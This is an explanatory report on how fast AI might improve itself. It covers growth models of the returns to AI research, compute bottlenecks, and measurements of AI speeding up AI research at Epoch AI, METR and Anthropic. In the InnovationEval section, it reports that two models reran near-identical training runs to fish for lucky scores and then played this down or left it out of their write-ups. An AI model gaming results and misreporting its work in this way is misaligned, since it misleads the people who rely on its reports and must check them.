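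A jump caused by strict scoring can still matter, because real tasks often require every step to be right too. A proof with one false step is invalid, and an intruder who can't get past the last lock takes nothing. So Schaeffer can be right about the underlying error while Yudkowsky is right that what an AI can do to the world may change abruptly. Anyone who measures errors per step can see this kind of jump coming, which gives people more warning than a sudden drop in the underlying error would.

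Under the model, AI must cut its error rate per step about 22-fold to go from 10% success on a task to 90%, whatever the task's length. That takes 4.5 doublings of the horizon, or about 19 months at 131 days per doubling. AI could therefore go from mostly failing at one kind of task to mostly succeeding in under two years. Doing so in a few weeks would require errors to fall far faster than they have so far, or AI to gain a missing capability that the task requires.

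### Benchmarks and everyday work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

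*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from general test scores gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October.

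The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The 26.7 hours is a projection from other tests into a range where METR considers even its own measurements unreliable. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as requests that are impossible or badly explained. If 19% of requests fail for such reasons, the AI must succeed at nearly 99% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which makes its horizon 18 times shorter under the constant-failure model. Better accuracy per step cannot prevent these failures, so a company's measured horizon could stay short while its models become much better at the work they can do.

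## Growth models of AI improving AI

As AI becomes more reliable, it can take over more of AI research. Whether this makes progress accelerate depends on two opposing effects. Each software improvement lets the same chips do more work, which enlarges the automated workforce. But researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more effort. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of these two effects for whole economies. When researchers apply it to AI, much of the takeoff dispute is about the value of one number, the returns to research, r.

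### The feedback equation

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let E be research effort. In the model, S grows at the rate

(dS/dt) / S = k × S^(−β) × E^λ

where k is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve halves each time efficiency doubles. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work.

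While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, the number of automated researchers that the chips can run is proportional to S. Putting S in place of E gives a growth rate proportional to

S^(λ − β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so researchers can try to measure r now, while people still do most of the work.

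In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months.

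In general, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1, this equals 2^(1/r − 1).

- At r = 1.2, the factor is 2^(−1/6), or 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. The lengths add up to 1/(1 − 0.89), so in the model infinitely many doublings fit into about nine times the length of the first.
- At r = 0.7, the factor is 2^0.43, or 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, five doublings take about ten months and the next five take more than three and a half years.

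| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.5 years | unlimited |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | unlimited |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

In this model, the imaginary forecasters Ana and Ben disagree about the value of r. Ana expects each doubling to take 30% less time than the last, which implies an r of about 2.1, while Ben expects each to take 30% more, which implies about 0.73. Christiano guesses that doubling the research would cut the compute needed for a given result to a quarter, which corresponds to an r of 2. His most extreme fast takeoff, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, requires β to be zero, meaning that ideas never get harder to find.

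How long the first doubling takes depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start, not on r. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expects this to become millions by the time AI can do all AI research. It guesses that software efficiency would then double every one or two months, instead of about every six. But the first AI able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people.

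### What ends the acceleration

Software efficiency cannot become infinite, because some program makes the best possible use of any given set of chips. As software approaches that limit, r must fall to zero. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Forethought argues that it is probably well above the level of the first fully automated AI researchers, because humans are merely the first species intelligent enough to do science. Training those AI systems will also probably take far more compute than a human brain uses while growing up, which leaves room for more efficient learning.

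Other limits could stop the acceleration earlier. Software might approach the limits of what neural networks can do, or developers might run out of training data for important skills. Experiments also need compute, and training a leading model can take months. Developers could use better algorithms to shorten training, but this would leave less of the efficiency gain for making models larger. For example, a company that makes training 30 times more efficient could cut the training time to a third and make the model ten times larger, instead of making it 30 times larger.

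*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how long each round of improvement takes. The feedback equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI must design, build and deploy each new version before the next round can begin. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year, so capability stays finite however much each round adds. Infinite growth in a finite time requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough. An endless series of rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a month and so on takes two months in total, but one with rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on takes infinitely long.

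Growth can still be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. An AI that improved itself twofold in the first month, fourfold in the second, eightfold in the third, and so on would be about two million times better after six months, even though each round of improvement took a month.

For takeoff, the length of the shortest possible round matters more than whether the curve ever reaches infinity. Suppose r is 1.2, the first doubling takes a month, each round produces one doubling, and no round can take less than a week. The one-week minimum then has no effect for about seven months, by which time efficiency has risen 8,000-fold. If no round can take less than a month, efficiency still doubles every month, but the doublings never speed up. Ord thinks an explosion would plausibly settle into a very fast exponential and later flatten out.

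Ord also shows that nobody can confirm or rule out infinite growth from measurements over a limited period, because such growth depends on how the relation between capability and progress continues after that period. An r above 1 today is evidence of acceleration, but r could be lower by the time AI has taken over the research. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 in the same cases.) The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's task horizon would become infinite if an AI stopped failing at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but that would not make the AI infinitely intelligent.

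### Estimates of r

If research effort and software efficiency have both grown exponentially for a long time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought gives a rough example for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew about 7% a year, so r was about 4.

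Epoch AI made a more careful estimate for computer vision. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to recognise images with a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

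Forethought then made three adjustments. Improvements in prompting, fine-tuning and model speed multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New abilities that do not show up as efficiency might double it again. The first two adjustments gave a best guess of about 1 to 4, which Forethought lowered to 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' supply of chips was also growing. The adjustments are as large as the differences between the original estimates and rest mostly on judgement.

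Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the number of published papers in each field. They also estimated it from OpenAI's spending and staff after November 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, as its share of research spending suggests, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r comes out just below 1.

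The table includes figures from Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates, among them one that Davidson and Houlden made for Forethought.

| Estimate | Basis | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's compute and staff | about 0.96 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
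| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the estimate of r based on papers about language models has a range entirely above 1, and Ho and Whitfill give several reasons to distrust it. Using only those papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that transformers took from computer vision. Using OpenAI's own spending leaves out academic research the company learned from. Including more of this outside work would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly than the AI companies. On the output side, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

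The equation may also fail for a workforce that grows very suddenly. Jones designed it for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year. It puts no limit on how much work researchers can do at the same time, so it implies that a large enough number of them would make enormous progress within minutes. Real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

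Still, an r well above 1 can last for decades. Davidson has estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Forethought thinks both estimates may be somewhat too high. Hardware did not see explosive progress, because people did the research and better chips did not produce more researchers.

### The compute bottleneck

A common objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research depends on experiments, and training models to test ideas takes compute. Beyond some point, a million more automated researchers would only be waiting for the same chips. Later discoveries would need more experiments than earlier ones, so progress would slow down.

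In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs uses about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits the speed of research no matter how many researchers there are.

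In the standard formula, if both inputs start with equal weight, the highest possible speed is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the present one.

| σ | Speed with 1,000 times as many researchers | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 32 times | unlimited |
| 2 | 266 times | unlimited |

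An Epoch AI essay cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could speed it up only about sixfold. Progress would slow again near that limit because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the feedback equation. If σ is above 1, an explosion still only requires r to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the researchers' share of research effort must exceed 1, so r would have to exceed 3 if compute made up two-thirds of the total. Ho and Whitfill therefore conclude that a compute bottleneck could cut all their estimates to a third, which would put every one below 1. If σ is below 1, acceleration cannot last unless ideas get easier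 to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in compute per employee with changes in the price of compute relative to pay. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, well within the range where compute and researchers are substitutes. They also counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, because the largest models grew so quickly. On this measure, σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero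 would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also increases.

| Data | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly records | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Both estimates are uncertain. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of their training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate for raw compute falls below 1 when they calculate prices differently. But a value of 0.89 would still allow research to go about 300 times faster if the inputs had equal weights,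 so how far the value is from 1 matters more than whether the inputs are called substitutes or complements.

Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates of σ from the wider economy cover small changes in the balance between workers and equipment, often over short periods. An explosion would multiply the number of researchers many thousands of times and also make them smarter and faster. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, because businesses reorganise around whatever is abundant, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research within weeks. Davidson considers a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. These judgements, like the thought experiment about slow corporations, depend on intuition about what abundant researchers could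 do.

His most important reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to research then double, so an explosion again requires only that r exceed 1, even if σ is low.

More efficient software increases the number of useful experiments only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a given size, rather than needing experiments that grow along with the best models. Davidson points out that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because AI companies were also hiring rapidly,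 which could have made up for the lost experiments. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs also grew with scale, so small experiments would have understated the value of one of the field's most important discoveries.

Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He expects a bottleneck would probably not matter much until an explosion was well under way. The table above partly supports this. With a σ of 0.83, having 1,000 times as many researchers still speeds up research tenfold, but having 100,000 times as many speeds it up only twentyfold.

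### Efficiency and capability

In the feedback equation, one excellent researcher is equivalent to some number of poor ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore has separate returns for capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (how much it gets done per unit of compute).

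Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks instantly, and research needs every task in fixed proportions. People can then spend all their time on the other 10%, so research speeds up at most tenfold, however efficient AI becomes. Now suppose AI can do every task, but the available chips can run only enough copies to replace 1,000 people. Making AI more capable would not increase that number. A lasting explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

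Tadepalli measures efficiency by the cost of running AI rather than training it, because the running cost determines how many automated researchers a company can have. Four estimates suggest that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, so r is 1.07.

Tadepalli uses METR's task horizons to measure capability. Judging by the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. After removing the growth in horizons that came from more compute, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of simulations, so it seems more likely to be the obstacle.

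This ranking depends on a generous measure of capability. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, but GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If AI kept failing at one essential kind of research task, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, longer horizons on other kinds of task would not remove the bottleneck.

The estimate for efficiency is just as uncertain. The four figures behind it range from 9% growth a year to more than threefold growth a year, which would put r anywhere from 0.1 to 1.4. The lowest figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and includes only gains that do not depend on scale. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model represents AI with better research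 judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, and it never reaches full automation.

### Models of the whole takeoff

Other models use the feedback to estimate dates. Davidson's compute-centric model, published in 2023, assumes that AI can do more of the economy's work as the effective compute used to train it grows. Takeoff begins when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ends when it could do all of them. Its length depends on how much more effective compute is needed at the end than at the start. If the gap were 10,000-fold, growth of twelvefold a year would close it in 3.7 years. In the model, growth accelerates during takeoff as investment rises and partly automated research improves chips and software. Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years, with roughly a 25% chance of less than one.

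This takeoff ends roughly where a software intelligence explosion would begin. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines takeoff by later milestones, from the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's software engineering, to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the group's estimate that this would take 1.5 years at full speed. In Gan's own model of the period, compute grows eightfold over the 18 months, so the estimate should not be read as a forecast of what software could do on fixed chips.

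The group's forecasts of when takeoff will begin have changed considerably. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than it had with its previous model, largely because it now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). An estimate of how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic had surprised them.

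Such changes occur partly because the model is very sensitive to some of its inputs. It has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and changing just one can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether task horizons grow faster than exponentially. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that disagreement about this parameter leads to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

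METR's simpler model has eight parameters and is built on deliberately conservative assumptions. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher in most simulations, and AI is between 1,000 and 10 million times more efficient. The result suggests that very rapid progress does not depend on the more aggressive assumptions in the AI Futures Project's model, though both models extend the same recent trends.

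### Which conclusions survive a change of assumptions

The dividing line at r = 1 is sharp in theory but matters less over the first year or two. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold gain takes about 7.7 months at r = 1.1, which counts as an explosion, and 14.5 months at r = 0.9, which does not. Both would leave people little time to react. If the first doubling takes six months instead, the same gain at r = 1.1 takes nearly four years. The initial speed-up therefore affects the danger at least as much as the exact value of r does.

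A fast start is plausible even if progress later dwindles, but a severe compute bottleneck would prevent it. Suppose the available chips let research go only twice as fast, cutting the doubling time for software efficiency from six months to three. At r = 0.7, software efficiency then grows about eightfold in the first year, which is slower than the recent twelvefold annual growth in effective compute.

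The prediction that progress dies out when r is below 1 assumes a fixed stock of chips. If compute grows at a steady rate and the number of automated researchers rises with both chips and software, the logarithm of software efficiency eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as the logarithm of compute. With compute growing fourfold a year and an r of 0.7, software would eventually improve about 25-fold a year for as long as compute kept growing at that rate. Growing compute is probably a more realistic assumption than a fixed stock of chips, since companies are unlikely to stop buying chips just as AI becomes able to do their research.

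The estimated probability of an explosion on fixed chips is the most sensitive to assumptions. It depends on whether r would stay above 1 without more compute, which we can't tell from historical data because compute, staff and software all grew together. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much less those with small budgets discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, although the most informative tests would need as much compute as training a leading model.

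## Experiments and records of AI doing AI research

A growth model of takeoff depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Researchers have tried to measure this speedup in controlled tests, where an AI system or a person using one works on a set problem, and from the records of companies that use AI to build AI. The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, but in a test published in October 2026, two leading models failed to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found.

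### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes this test, which Epoch AI calls InnovationEval. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from early 2026 in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had to find a new method of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, with 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared how much each model's method improved on a strong existing method with how much SDPO did. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

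Sol achieved 15% when scores were compared after similar running times. A more generous reading gives it 35%, but its method made training much slower. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from methods it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a lucky score more likely even if the method is useless. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. People would therefore have to check every result, which would use up some of the time AI saves.

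Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, and Fable 5 did not either when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

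The test covers only one technique, and the standard is high because SDPO is a published success. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably do worse. A fairer comparison would be with a group of human researchers given the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Still, the results are good evidence that the leading public models of mid-2026 could not run the research loop without people.

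### Research without a score to beat

InnovationEval told the models which numbers to improve, but much research starts with a vaguer question, and someone has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work with a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers gave AI agents the central question of a good but still unpublished paper and asked the paper's own authors to grade the result. They considered blind peer review an unreliable judge of AI-written papers, because reviewers have too little time and their verdicts depend heavily on chance.

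Kirgis and colleagues did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard on an answer that differs from theirs. But they are also among the best placed to notice when an agent has missed the point of the question.

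Anthropic got a much better result in April 2026 on a problem with a clear score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from what the weak supervisor could do alone to what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

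Anthropic's other standard test shows an even larger gain. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

These results are consistent with each other if AI's ability to do research depends heavily on feedback. An agent speeding up code can try a change, time it and know almost immediately whether it worked. In InnovationEval, every trial was an expensive training run with a noisy result, and the shadow evaluations had no score. If this explanation is right, AI will automate some parts of AI research long before others, and the slow parts will limit the overall speed of research.

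### Timing people with and without AI

AI can also speed up research by helping people without replacing them. METR ran the best-known experiment on this between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The developers took about 20% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Before the trial they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

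METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they stopped trusting the data. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI made half of all developers three times as fast and did nothing for the rest, and the first half stayed away, the trial would find no effect. Becker and colleagues had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and they could not reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer had several AI agents working at once.

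The next design avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

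This is a large gain between two models from the same company, but it does not measure how much faster people are with AI than without it. The task has a clear score and quick feedback, the conditions in which AI does best. The measurement also counted only active human time, so it left out the hours when the AI worked unattended. The 2025 slowdown and the 2026 speed-up therefore measure different things, and we cannot combine them into a trend. The slowdown result is too old to describe current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

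### What the laboratories' records contain

Anthropic's figures come from its daily work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

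The amount of code can grow much faster than the amount of useful software. MIT researchers followed 100,000 developers and found that the amount of code had grown 17-fold but software by only about 30%, according to DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026).

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) considered a similar survey in the company's February risk report weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's poor record at answering such questions. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their output by the same factor, they actually produced about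 2.7 times as much as they would have without AI.

Anthropic tested models' research judgement using 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly, so a score of 51% does not mean that Opus 4.5 had equalled them. With 129 cases, each percentage also has a margin of error of almost nine points. The improvement is probably real, but it was measured by one Claude model judging another.

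The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* that Sol, given a short and rather vague prompt, chose the training settings and chips for a smaller model and then ran the post-training script, but an OpenAI employee later qualified the claim. OpenAI also reports in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

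### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure this with data that outsiders do not normally see. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most information about the technology and its risks had come from the AI companies themselves.

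Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the analysis.

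For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year of progress at the later rate equals almost two years at the earlier one.

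| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The figure of 1.4 is the biggest problem for the main estimate. METR says this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on a growing number of the tests, which makes its latest models harder to compare.

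METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced it too in late 2025. If progress is now 2 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would make it 1.24 times as fast.

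Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

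Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Its public risk report in August described a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. Whether the speed-up reaches 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning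 threshold.

The report is more consistent with the controlled tests than its headline suggests. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". So the acceleration that METR measured comes mostly from people working with AI. InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations did not try to measure that effect.

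### From lines of code to faster progress

A company can let AI write most of its code and still progress only slightly faster. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI takes over 80% of the writing and needs no supervision, it saves 24% of the week, which makes the engineer about 32% faster. If checking the AI's code takes half of the saved time, the engineer is only about 14% faster. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and perfectly, the engineer would be about 43% faster.

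The gain shrinks again between the speed of staff's work and the overall progress of models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward, asking how much faster researchers must be if overall progress has doubled.

Better models come from more training compute and better software, and AI assistance speeds up only the software. If training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, compute supplies 2 doublings of effective compute a year and software about 1.6. To double this total of 3.6 if compute growth stayed the same, software would have to supply 5.2 doublings a year, 3.3 times its current number. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

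Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments count equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of the researchers' speed. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires researchers to be 4 to 9 times as fast. The table applies the same reasoning to fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in software. Its last column gives experiments two-thirds of the weight, their share in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI.

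| Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of overall progress | Overall, if experiments count for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 times | 1.15 times | 1.07 times | 1.04 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.44 times | 1.26 times |
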